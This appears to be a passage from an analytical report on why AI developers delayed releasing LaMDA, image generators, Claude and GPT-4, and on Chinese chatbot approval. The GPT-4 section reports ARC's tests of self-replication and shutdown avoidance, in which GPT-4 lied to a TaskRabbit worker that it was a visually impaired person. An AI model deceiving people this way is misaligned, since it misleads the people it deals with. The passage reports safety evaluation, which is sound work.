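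Dean's two reasons are connected. Billions of people used Google's search engine and expected to trust its answers. ChatGPT had just reached a million users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling them not to rely on it for anything important. Google had also been publicly embarrassed several times. In 2015, its photo service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas. In late 2020 and early 2021, it pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over research, though Google denied firing Gebru. Dean also had reason to choose his words carefully, because he was answering employees who thought the company had made a mistake, and he could expect what he said at a large meeting to leak.

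The evidence about advertising is less direct. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in revenue in 2022. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared a public demo could damage both that business and the company's reputation. An unreliable chatbot could make people trust Google less, while a good one could answer their questions without a page of links and advertisements.

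Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had left Google, said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, from May 2023, that Google had held back because it was unwilling to undermine its existing revenue, not because it was cautious. Kelly reports in ITPro that Suleyman later, as head of Microsoft's AI division, described LaMDA as "ChatGPT before ChatGPT". Suleyman knew Google well, but he was working for a competitor on both occasions. Executives did not cite advertising in any of the refusals that Fox Business describes, although they would have had little reason to mention it to the researchers.

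Cost probably mattered least to the decision to refuse a demo, because Google could have limited the cost by limiting the number of users. Offering a model to billions of search users would have been much more expensive. Meena wrote 20 candidate replies for every one it sent, and the much larger LaMDA could also run several searches and rewrite its reply. Cost later affected the product Google released. When Pichai announced Bard in February 2023, he said it would start on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power.

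Worries about its reputation and factual errors explain most of what Google did before ChatGPT. They explain why it published papers and recorded conversations, which it could select, but refused to let outsiders enter their own prompts. Fear of losing advertising income may have made executives more cautious, but it does not explain why they also refused access to outside researchers, who would have taken little business from Google Search.

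### The departure of LaMDA's developers

De Freitas and Shazeer had asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demo. When the two men prepared to leave Google, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it.

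They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. Its product, Character.AI, came out in 2022 and let people talk to chatbots that played historical figures such as Socrates or stock types such as psychologists. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In 2024, Google paid to license Character's technology and hired both men back. They may have had other reasons to leave, such as owning part of a new company, but both had told colleagues they were frustrated at not getting the chatbot released. The delay therefore left Google without two of the people best able to turn LaMDA into a product when it needed one.

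### The code red and Bard

Google changed its approach within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Insurance Journal reports that by December 2022, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" and decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Google still sounded cautious in public that month, when James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" in AI (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

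Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her team in December that it might have to compromise to speed up launches. Google scored products on several measures before release. Engineers would still need to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, rather than the 99% the team might otherwise have aimed for. Workers also told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI products.

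Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft introduced a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Mollman (2023) described the demo as "demoralizing" and reported that employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a meeting in early March.

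Many employees had already seen more serious problems with Bard. One tester called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February, an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

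Google told the Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. But Bard still had the faults that Dean had given in December as reasons to wait, so improvements to the model cannot explain the timing. Google came close to admitting this when it said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it was not perfect.

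The timing of Bard's release is consistent with Google having withheld its earlier chatbots to protect its reputation. By then, Microsoft had drawn some of the criticism of chatbots and had limited the length of Bing's chats after users reported disturbing replies. The timing is equally consistent with Google fearing for its search income, because Microsoft was now offering a chatbot inside a rival search engine.

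The matching time is 561 days, counting from LaMDA's announcement to ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It is shorter if Character.AI, a company founded by LaMDA developers, counts as the first comparable rival. Google opened Bard about 670 days after announcing LaMDA, at first only to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain. It dropped the list in May 2023, which makes the holding time almost two years.

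Google also lost staff over its faster approach. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, said he left in February 2023 because Google would not deal with ethical problems in AI directly. Google kept the new policy nevertheless. Liz Reid, who became head of Google Search, later told employees that occasional mistakes would not stop the company from adding AI features to search, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

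## Text-to-image models before and after Stable Diffusion, 2021 to 2022

While Google was keeping LaMDA from the public, it was also withholding text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description. OpenAI let people use its model, DALL-E 2, but admitted them slowly and restricted pictures of faces. In August 2022, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of a competing model, Stable Diffusion, with few restrictions. This release does not seem to have ended the other developers' restraint on its own. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later, but it had already begun inviting a million people in July, and Google kept its image models closed for more than a year after the release.

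### DALL-E and DALL-E 2

OpenAI presented the first DALL-E in January 2021 with samples such as a chair in the shape of an avocado, but did not open the system to the public. The pictures were only 256 by 256 pixels, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*.

Outside developers then published models such as ruDALL-E and minDALL-E. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), Google researchers compared their new model, Parti, with some of these, taking the older models' scores from an earlier study. In the comparison, a second model wrote a caption for each generated picture, and the scores measured how closely the caption matched the original description. On one such score, Parti got 84, minDALL-E 48 and ruDALL-E 39. By mid-2022, free image generators existed, but they were much weaker than the companies' best internal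 models.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 (Kahn, 2022, *Move over, Photoshop*). It used diffusion, which starts from a pattern of random dots and gradually turns it into a picture (TNW, 2022). It produced images four times as wide as the first DALL-E's and could edit part of an existing picture.

OpenAI had tried to make DALL·E 2 safer before anyone outside the company used it. Bouchard (2022), in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, explains that the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data and removed near-duplicates so that the model would be less likely to memorise images. The filtering also made the model draw fewer women, which OpenAI partly corrected by changing how much weight the remaining images had in training.

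In February 2022, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in its text-to-image model, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Tiku's Washington Post report, *AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger* (2022), gives the fullest account of their advice. It is reprinted in phpfastnews' *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2024). OpenAI's system card listed targeted harassment, bullying and exploitation as a principal concern. It also reported that the model drew only white men when asked for a lawyer and only Asian women when asked for a flight attendant.

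The outside researchers recommended opening the model only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. About 400 people had access, including employees, board members, academics and artists, and they could not use the pictures commercially. The researchers also recommended removing the ability to generate or upload realistic faces, but OpenAI kept face generation. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, told the Post that removing the feature would prevent the company from working out how to offer it safely. OpenAI instead asked testers not to share realistic faces on social media, which limited how far a fake could spread but relied on their cooperation.

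The system card, as quoted by Vox, also warned that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in the same technology. Keeping the number of users small did nothing to reduce that risk. Competition was already affecting OpenAI. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers were eager to publish because they saw that "others were catching up".

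### Imagen and Parti

Google published a paper on its Imagen model in May 2022 and one on Parti in June. It released no code or public demonstration for either.

The Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), warns that people could use such models for harassment and misinformation, but says more about the training data. Google had trained Imagen on about 460 million captioned images of its own and 400 million from LAION-400M, a public dataset collected from the web. Google had filtered part of this data, but an audit of LAION-400M had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and the paper cites the audit in judging Imagen unsuitable for public use. In small internal tests, Imagen also tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when drawing people at work.

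Imagen was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. Google showed raters a real image and one from Imagen and asked which looked more photorealistic. They chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The figure rose to about 44% without descriptions that mentioned people. In its paper, Google gave this weakness as another reason not to release the model. It is a good reason to delay a product, but it does not fit well with a fear of fake photographs, since a model that draws people badly is less useful to a forger.

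Parti's results make that fear more plausible. Raters compared its pictures with real images retrieved for the same descriptions and judged Parti's more realistic 45% of the time. Google told the Post that it was withholding both models because of bias, harassment and misinformation.

The Imagen paper treats products for the public as largely outside its scope. It promises to look for a way to balance outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted access, but gives no date and no test that Imagen would have to pass. In contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, wrote in *DALL•E 2* on the day of the preview that he hoped to launch a product "this summer", after researchers and artists had helped the company reduce the harms and people had had some time to adapt.

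### The rivals

People on OpenAI's waiting list could already use DALL-E mini, a free open-source program later renamed Craiyon. Freethink's *Text-to-image AIs are changing art forever* recommended it to readers who did not want to wait, but warned that its results might be less impressive.

Midjourney was a more serious competitor. It opened its test version to everyone in mid-July 2022, according to *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022). Users typed requests to a bot on the chat service Discord, where Midjourney's server soon reached the limit of two million members. Its pictures tended to look like paintings, whereas DALL-E 2 was better at realistic ones. Midjourney therefore suited illustrators as a substitute for DALL-E 2, but was less suited to people who wanted to fake photographs.

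Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August, which let anyone run a capable image generator without supervision. The project's leader, Emad Mostaque, told the Post that restrictions like OpenAI's were a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) describes Stable Diffusion as having next to no safety filters.

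Stable Diffusion's developers could build on published research into latent diffusion. Many diffusion models work on an image's pixels, which takes a lot of computing. Latent diffusion first compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers, removes the noise from those, and expands the result into a full image. Academic researchers had made this method public before Google finished Imagen, and raters in the Imagen paper preferred Imagen to the researchers' model. The training data was also public. Google had treated the flaws in LAION-400M as a reason to keep Imagen closed, while Stable Diffusion's developers trained on a larger collection from the same organisation and released their model.

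Training Stable Diffusion reportedly cost about $600,000, roughly fourteen times the computing cost of Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2, but a start-up with investors could easily afford it. Google's tests of Parti also suggest that a good image generator did not have to be very large. They used a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. DALL-E 2 scored 10.4, the full Parti, with 20 billion parameters, scored 7.2, and a version of Parti with only 750 million parameters scored 10.7. The Parti paper warns against relying on this score alone, because two models with nearly equal scores had produced pictures of very different quality. Even so, a company that withheld an image generator in 2022 could expect far smaller competitors to build something similar.

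### How OpenAI widened access

| Date in 2022 | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI | Preview of DALL-E 2 for selected users |
| 18 May | OpenAI | Up to 1,000 new users a week |
| 21 June | OpenAI | Users may share realistic faces of invented people |
| Mid-July | Midjourney | Open test version |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Paid test version, with a million invitations to follow |
| 22 August | Stability AI | Weights of Stable Diffusion |
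| 19 September | OpenAI | Users may upload and edit photographs with faces |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Anyone can sign up |
| 3 November | OpenAI | Any API customer can build on DALL-E |

DALL-E 2's matching time, counted from 6 April, is 138 days if Stable Diffusion was the first comparable rival and about 100 days if Midjourney was. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reports that the waiting list ended on 28 September, so the holding time was 175 days. OpenAI therefore kept some people waiting for 37 days after they could download Stable Diffusion. Most users waited less, since more than 1.5 million people were already using DALL-E 2 when the list ended.

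The largest increase in access came before Stable Diffusion. In May, Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week, a rate at which a million invitations would have taken about 19 years. OpenAI offered that many within weeks in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), which also introduced prices and allowed commercial use. (A timeline that OpenAI published in September puts this step in June, but the announcement itself is dated 20 July.)

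Midjourney had opened only about a week earlier. That may have affected the exact day of OpenAI's launch, but OpenAI could hardly have prepared a paid service for a million people in a week, and Altman had already named that summer for the launch in April. OpenAI had also relaxed its rule on sharing faces in June, before either rival opened. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) reports that OpenAI felt able to do this because it could now block attempts to depict public figures.

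Stable Diffusion's release better explains OpenAI's decision on 19 September 2022, four weeks after the weights appeared, to let users upload and edit photographs with faces. This was one of the features the outside researchers had advised against. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* notes that OpenAI had allowed it in an early test version and then removed it for safety reasons. Verdict (2022) called the feature's return controversial and pointed out that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had fewer restrictions.

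In a letter to users, reproduced in *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (Nono.MA, 2022), OpenAI gave other reasons for allowing edits to faces again. People missed trying out hairstyles on themselves, film-makers wanted to edit scenes with actors, and a surgeon had been using the model to show patients what reconstructive surgery might look like. The letter also said that OpenAI had improved its filters and built new ways to detect misuse. Users still needed consent from anyone whose picture they uploaded. OpenAI ended the waiting list nine days later and, in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), again credited better safety systems and what it had learned from users.

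The new safeguards are consistent with OpenAI's earlier fear of misuse, but Stable Diffusion may also have influenced the timing. Its release had reduced the harm that OpenAI could prevent by waiting and had given customers a free alternative. Either would have been a reason to move faster. OpenAI was probably already preparing an open launch, and Stable Diffusion brought it forward, perhaps by weeks. The API followed in November. *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reports that three million people were by then making four million images a day. OpenAI did not release DALL-E 2's weights during this period.

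Google did not follow with a public release of Imagen. If Stable Diffusion counts as comparable, Imagen's matching time is 91 days, counting from 23 May, when Google published the paper. It could be longer, because raters had preferred Imagen to both DALL-E 2 and the earlier latent diffusion model. The public could make images with a successor, Imagen 2, in Bard from the start of February 2024, so the holding time is about 20 months.

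Google kept its image models from general release for about 17 months after Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download in August 2022. If misuse had been Google's only concern, it would have had much less reason to wait after that. But Stable Diffusion's release did not remove stereotypes from Imagen's pictures or pornography from its training data, and it did not protect Google from criticism for either. The wait therefore fits Google's stated concerns about bias and data, as well as the concern for its reputation that had already delayed its chatbots.

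### Misuse on open and closed systems

OpenAI reported that users had made more than three million images with DALL-E 2 by 18 May. It said its checks for misuse had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The Decoder applied this rate to all three million images and estimated about 450 violations, which is too high if users neither downloaded nor shared most of their images.

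The rate is encouraging, but it comes from a small group of selected users and leaves out anything the checks missed. It also omits requests the filters blocked, which would be the best evidence of what they prevented. By September, the Post's reporter could upload and edit well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. She also got realistic pictures of Black Lives Matter protesters breaking down the gates of the White House, although OpenAI's rules prohibited political and violent images.

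Midjourney, which also ran its model on its own servers, had worse incidents. In July, a user reported finding child sexual abuse images that someone had made with the service, some of which had reached its public feed. The user said that Midjourney's staff dealt with the report. The company had 40 moderators and added more filters. Hosting a model does not prevent the worst abuse, but it lets the company remove the images from its service and block the person responsible. Companies can also use this control for other purposes, as with a generator that the Chinese company Baidu released the same month, which would not produce images of Tiananmen Square.

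Stability AI could not do the same for copies on other people's computers. Within weeks of the release, users on Discord described attempts to make sexualised pictures of an actress, in which the model mostly showed her as a child, and complained about similar pictures of a climate activist. Verdict called pornographic deepfakes a "sad staple" of services such as Stable Diffusion. Mostaque replied that people who used the technology unethically should be ashamed and take responsibility, and said his company had released software to block unsafe images.

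These reports show that open release led to abuse quickly, but not how common the abuse was. Nobody can calculate a rate for Stable Diffusion like the one OpenAI published, because people who run their own copy do not have to report what they make. The comparison with DALL-E 2 is also uneven, because OpenAI's figures cover the months when it was choosing its users.

After August 2022, OpenAI's rules on faces could no longer keep the capability from anyone willing to install another program. They could still stop people who would misuse a website but would not install a program, and OpenAI has kept checks of this kind. The system card for a much later product, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, describes separate classifiers that examine the written request, any picture the user uploads, and the finished image before the user sees it.

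## Anthropic's early Claude and OpenAI's finished GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had an early version of Claude, and in August OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Neither company launched its model until March 2023. Anthropic later said that it had waited to avoid starting a race. OpenAI gave a similar fear as one reason for testing GPT-4 for so long, but during that testing it released ChatGPT, and Google declared a "code red" within weeks.

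| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins recruiting outside testers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft introduces the new Bing, which uses a version of GPT-4 |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic explains why it kept Claude back |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 and Anthropic launches Claude |

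### What Anthropic had in 2022

The earliest public account is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which appeared six days before Claude's launch. In it, Anthropic said that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. TIME later reported that Anthropic finished a model in the summer of 2022. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, has described a version that friends and family used in Slack. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that "an early version" of Claude 1 existed before ChatGPT, according to NDTV.

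These dates are compatible because fine-tuning a trained model into a chatbot takes time. Anthropic could have trained the underlying model in the spring and had a usable assistant by the summer. The model it launched in March 2023 was probably a later, better version, which would explain why Amodei calls the 2022 one early.

It is harder to know how good the early version was. None of these accounts includes test results for it, and all of them depend on what Anthropic or its founders said after ChatGPT had become a success. Anthropic had no famous chatbot of its own by then, which gave it some reason to mention that it could have had one first.

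### The stated motive and the cost

Anthropic argued in 2023 that it needed large models because some safety problems might appear only in them, and some safety methods worked only on them. It also recognised that building such models could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Keeping Claude for research was a compromise between these two concerns. The company said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

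Amodei was more direct in 2026, saying Anthropic had feared that a release would set off an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said the race began once another company launched, and Anthropic could then release its own model, "but probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision to wait very expensive and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by making it.

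Anthropic may well have lost as much as Amodei claims, but it could hardly have known that in the summer of 2022. Even OpenAI's staff did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. Anthropic gave up a chance of unknown value, which takes less resolve than turning down an obvious market. It may also have lacked the chips and staff to serve millions of people, though Amodei did not give that as a reason.

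Anthropic's timing after ChatGPT is also informative. If fear of starting a race had been the only obstacle, the company could have launched Claude in December. It took 104 days. It probably spent some of that time making Claude into a product, so the model of 2022 was probably not ready to sell, and an earlier decision to release it might not have put it in public hands at once. (Customers still had to request access in March 2023, so the launch fell short of general availability in the strict sense.)

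A 2023 CSET brief on costly signals treated the business Anthropic lost through the delay as an instalment cost, meaning one that the sender of a signal bears over time instead of at the start. It presented the delay as proof that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly objected to the comparison.

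CSET's reading has a weakness, because a signal only works if others receive it. Anthropic made no announcement in 2022, so it could have launched Claude at any time without breaking a promise, and competitors had no public act of restraint to respond to. The delay is reasonable evidence of what Anthropic wanted, but it could not have reassured a rival that was deciding whether to hurry.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

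ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. Altman announced ChatGPT as "an early demo" and "very much a research release", in posts collected by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Willison also cites a February 2023 Forbes report that OpenAI almost didn't release it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody at the company had been very enthusiastic about it.

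Expectations for ChatGPT inside OpenAI were low. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023), many employees did not notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. Others bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

The Atlantic also reported that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI before the launch. This is plausible, because Anthropic had let friends and family use its model and many of its staff had former colleagues at OpenAI. The leaders of the two companies were on bad terms. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi quotes an account of an angry meeting before Amodei, his sister Daniela and other colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic.

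There is a rumour that ChatGPT exists largely because someone at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. One commentator who suggested this in 2023 called it his best guess, but gave it only about a 30% probability.

OpenAI had other reasons to launch ChatGPT. According to its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, so a public chatbot was useful preparation for the stronger model. Although OpenAI expected little demand for ChatGPT, it could still have rushed the launch for fear of being second. Talk of Claude may have brought the launch forward, but the evidence supports no stronger claim. OpenAI had been working on language models for years and already had GPT-4 waiting, so it would very likely have released a chatbot within months anyway.

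If the rumours did hurry OpenAI, Anthropic's restraint achieved less than Amodei believes, because competitors can learn that a model exists even when it is withheld. The restraint might still have had some effect, since rumours reach only a few competitors and a public product also reaches their investors and customers, and it was ChatGPT's popularity that alarmed Google.

Amodei's estimate of a few months fits the dates. If Anthropic had an assistant ready in the summer of 2022, the public got a comparable one three to six months later. The usual matching and holding times do not apply, because Anthropic made no announcement to count from. Amodei also said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful such models were. Google had LaMDA and OpenAI had GPT-4, so the wait delayed public access but probably did little to slow the laboratories' own research.

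### Did Anthropic promise never to push the frontier?

Several people came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a general policy of letting other developers release first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said so in an online comment that later disappeared. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, recalled discussing the subject with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only the second-best to the public, and would wait for a competitor before offering anything stronger. A critic of the company has since reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which had also invested early in Anthropic, had the same impression.

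Some Anthropic employees have denied that this was ever a commitment. In private conversations that others later recounted, they described it as a strategic priority of the time. Another defence is that the company had spoken of staying at the frontier and its supporters misremembered this as a promise to stay behind it. An observer who spoke to an employee in early 2023 heard that the company wanted to be near the front for its research, but not in front, because that would speed up the race.

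The written record supports the employees on the narrow question of whether Anthropic made a promise. In March 2023, Anthropic said it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and that it must try not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Neither statement rules out releasing the best model in the world. Anthropic also planned to make public commitments about when it would develop more capable models, but those would depend on its safety standards, not on what rivals had released.

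The listeners' accounts nevertheless agree on what Amodei told people in private. Branwen's conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT's launch, which makes it some of the best evidence that Anthropic's later explanation for holding back Claude was not made up afterward. However, his account is from memory, and he wrote it down after the dispute had begun. Most likely, Amodei described his intentions and his listeners took them as a commitment. An investor or recruit who relied on that commitment could reasonably have felt misled, and Amodei would have had reason to correct them.

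Anthropic's first two releases fitted the policy Branwen described. GPT-4 came out on the same day as the first Claude, and Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4 in most respects, although it could read longer documents. The argument became heated in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models available.

Anthropic's defenders replied that the advance was small. Apart from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Claude 3 did not score much better than the original GPT-4, and it scored worse than the version OpenAI had released in November 2023. On that reading, Anthropic had matched what a rival had been selling for months. But under a policy of offering only the second-best model, the company could not have advertised a new lead, whatever the exact scores. Later Claude models have repeatedly advanced the frontier, so if such a policy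 ever existed, Anthropic has dropped it without saying so, which is its critics' most reasonable complaint.

Anthropic also reportedly told investors that it hoped to get so far ahead that competitors could not catch up. This can be consistent with what Moskovitz had heard, though it sounds like the opposite, because a company can build the best model and sell a weaker one. It could also use the unreleased model to discourage rivals, who would know that it could respond to any launch by releasing something stronger. In that case, a promise about releases would have done little to limit the race to develop better models.

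### What OpenAI did with GPT-4's months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it six and a half to seven and a half months later, depending on the day training ended. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* attributes the company's six months of safety work partly to fear that a launch would start a race. Another version of the card gives eight months. Some of the safety work had begun before training finished.

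From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in subjects such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and disinformation. They tried to get harmful output from GPT-4, and OpenAI revised the model and had them test it again. The first version they tested, called GPT-4-early in the GPT-4 system card, followed instructions and had few protections. It could help plan attacks and find websites that sold illegal goods. It was poor at listing targets for fraud, but it could draft a convincing deceptive email if given facts about the victim.

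One expert connected GPT-4 to programs for searching the scientific literature, altering molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar compounds that were on sale. The GPT-4 System Card warns that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous chemicals.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive on its own by making money, copying itself to other servers and avoiding shutdown. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at surviving on its own. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

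ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could read longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the released version before anyone could judge that version reliably. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting for that work, so ARC's test was a useful early look but not a condition for release.

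Over the same months, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more kinds of harmful requests and to make things up less often, and it built classifiers to detect misuse. On OpenAI's own tests, the released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at keeping to a text it had been given. OpenAI tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, and still called the model's protections limited and brittle.

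Sceptics have questioned whether this was a delay. Fine-tuning is a normal part of making a chatbot, and a model that makes up fewer facts and follows instructions better is also easier to sell, so OpenAI would have needed some of those months even without a safety programme. The outside testing and the work on refusals could run alongside the commercial work, and OpenAI has not said when it could have launched a version fit for customers. Caution therefore delayed the release by at most seven and a half months.

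### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI also hired forecasters, chosen for their records in prediction contests, and asked them how different launch plans would affect the race between developers. The forecasters predicted that the race would accelerate less if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3.

OpenAI reported this advice and released the model anyway. It called its forecasting methods experimental and noted that recent launches had shown that a quiet announcement has limited effect when the public can easily try something new. This description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not name it. OpenAI did not explain in the card how it weighed the predicted benefit of six more months against the drawbacks of waiting.

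By March 2023, delaying GPT-4 further was less attractive than it would have been the previous autumn, because Anthropic and Google were about to open their own chatbots. OpenAI had created much of this pressure itself by releasing ChatGPT, which started the competition that the forecasters were supposed to help it avoid. OpenAI did keep image input out of GPT-4's general launch, and the system card does not cover it.

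### Microsoft's tests in India and the launch of Bing

OpenAI did not have sole control of GPT-4 during these months. It had shared the model with Microsoft, its main investor, in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft was building it into the Bing search engine. The companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft says they established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

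In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had nevertheless tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance (summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*). The users did not know which model they were using, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. A Microsoft spokesman had earlier denied to the New York Times that the tests involved GPT-4, but the company confirmed that they did after The New Yorker's article appeared.

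In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". This may have been true of most of the tests, but Microsoft left out the important one. Futurism's *Beta Busted* found that testers were complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's own forum by late November 2022. The complaints do not establish which version each tester had, so they may have been using an earlier model. Either way, Microsoft had warning of the chatbot's behaviour more than two months before it launched the new Bing.

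OpenAI also urged Microsoft to go slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechYes, because the unreleased version of GPT-4 might give inaccurate and strange answers and would take time to fix. Microsoft released the chatbot to a limited number of users in February 2023. Within days, it was insulting people, and it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Fortune (2023) reported that both companies hurried to reassure the public, and Microsoft soon limited the length of the chats.

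Some members of the public were using a form of GPT-4 five weeks before its official release, and some people in India had used one the year before. Neither group had the version on which OpenAI finished its safety work in March. OpenAI made its own customers wait while a partner with a copy of the model followed a different schedule. The review board was supposed to hold both companies to the same schedule, but it did not stop the tests in India.

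## Chinese chatbots waiting for government approval, 2023

On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI launched GPT-4 and Anthropic launched Claude, the Chinese search company Baidu presented a chatbot called Ernie Bot. Only invited people could use it until 31 August, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, approved a first group of chatbots and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone. Unlike the developers in the earlier cases, who chose to wait, Baidu and its Chinese competitors needed the regulator's permission. They were in little danger of losing customers to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in China.

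### ChatYuan and ChatGPT in February

Chinese companies already knew the risk of releasing a chatbot that gave the wrong political answers. On 3 February 2023, the Hangzhou company Yuanyu Intelligent launched ChatYuan, which the press called China's first ChatGPT-style chatbot. Users soon posted screenshots of its replies about the weak economy and Xi Jinping. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'* reports that the chatbot also called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression, a description the Chinese government does not use.

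According to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023), ChatYuan posted a notice on 9 February saying that it had suspended its service for violating regulations. A later notice gave maintenance as the reason. Taiwan News dates the suspension to three days after the launch, not six. The notices do not show whether officials ordered the suspension or Yuanyu acted before being told to. Yuanyu told the South China Morning Post that the system filtered certain keywords and that human moderators would start the following week.

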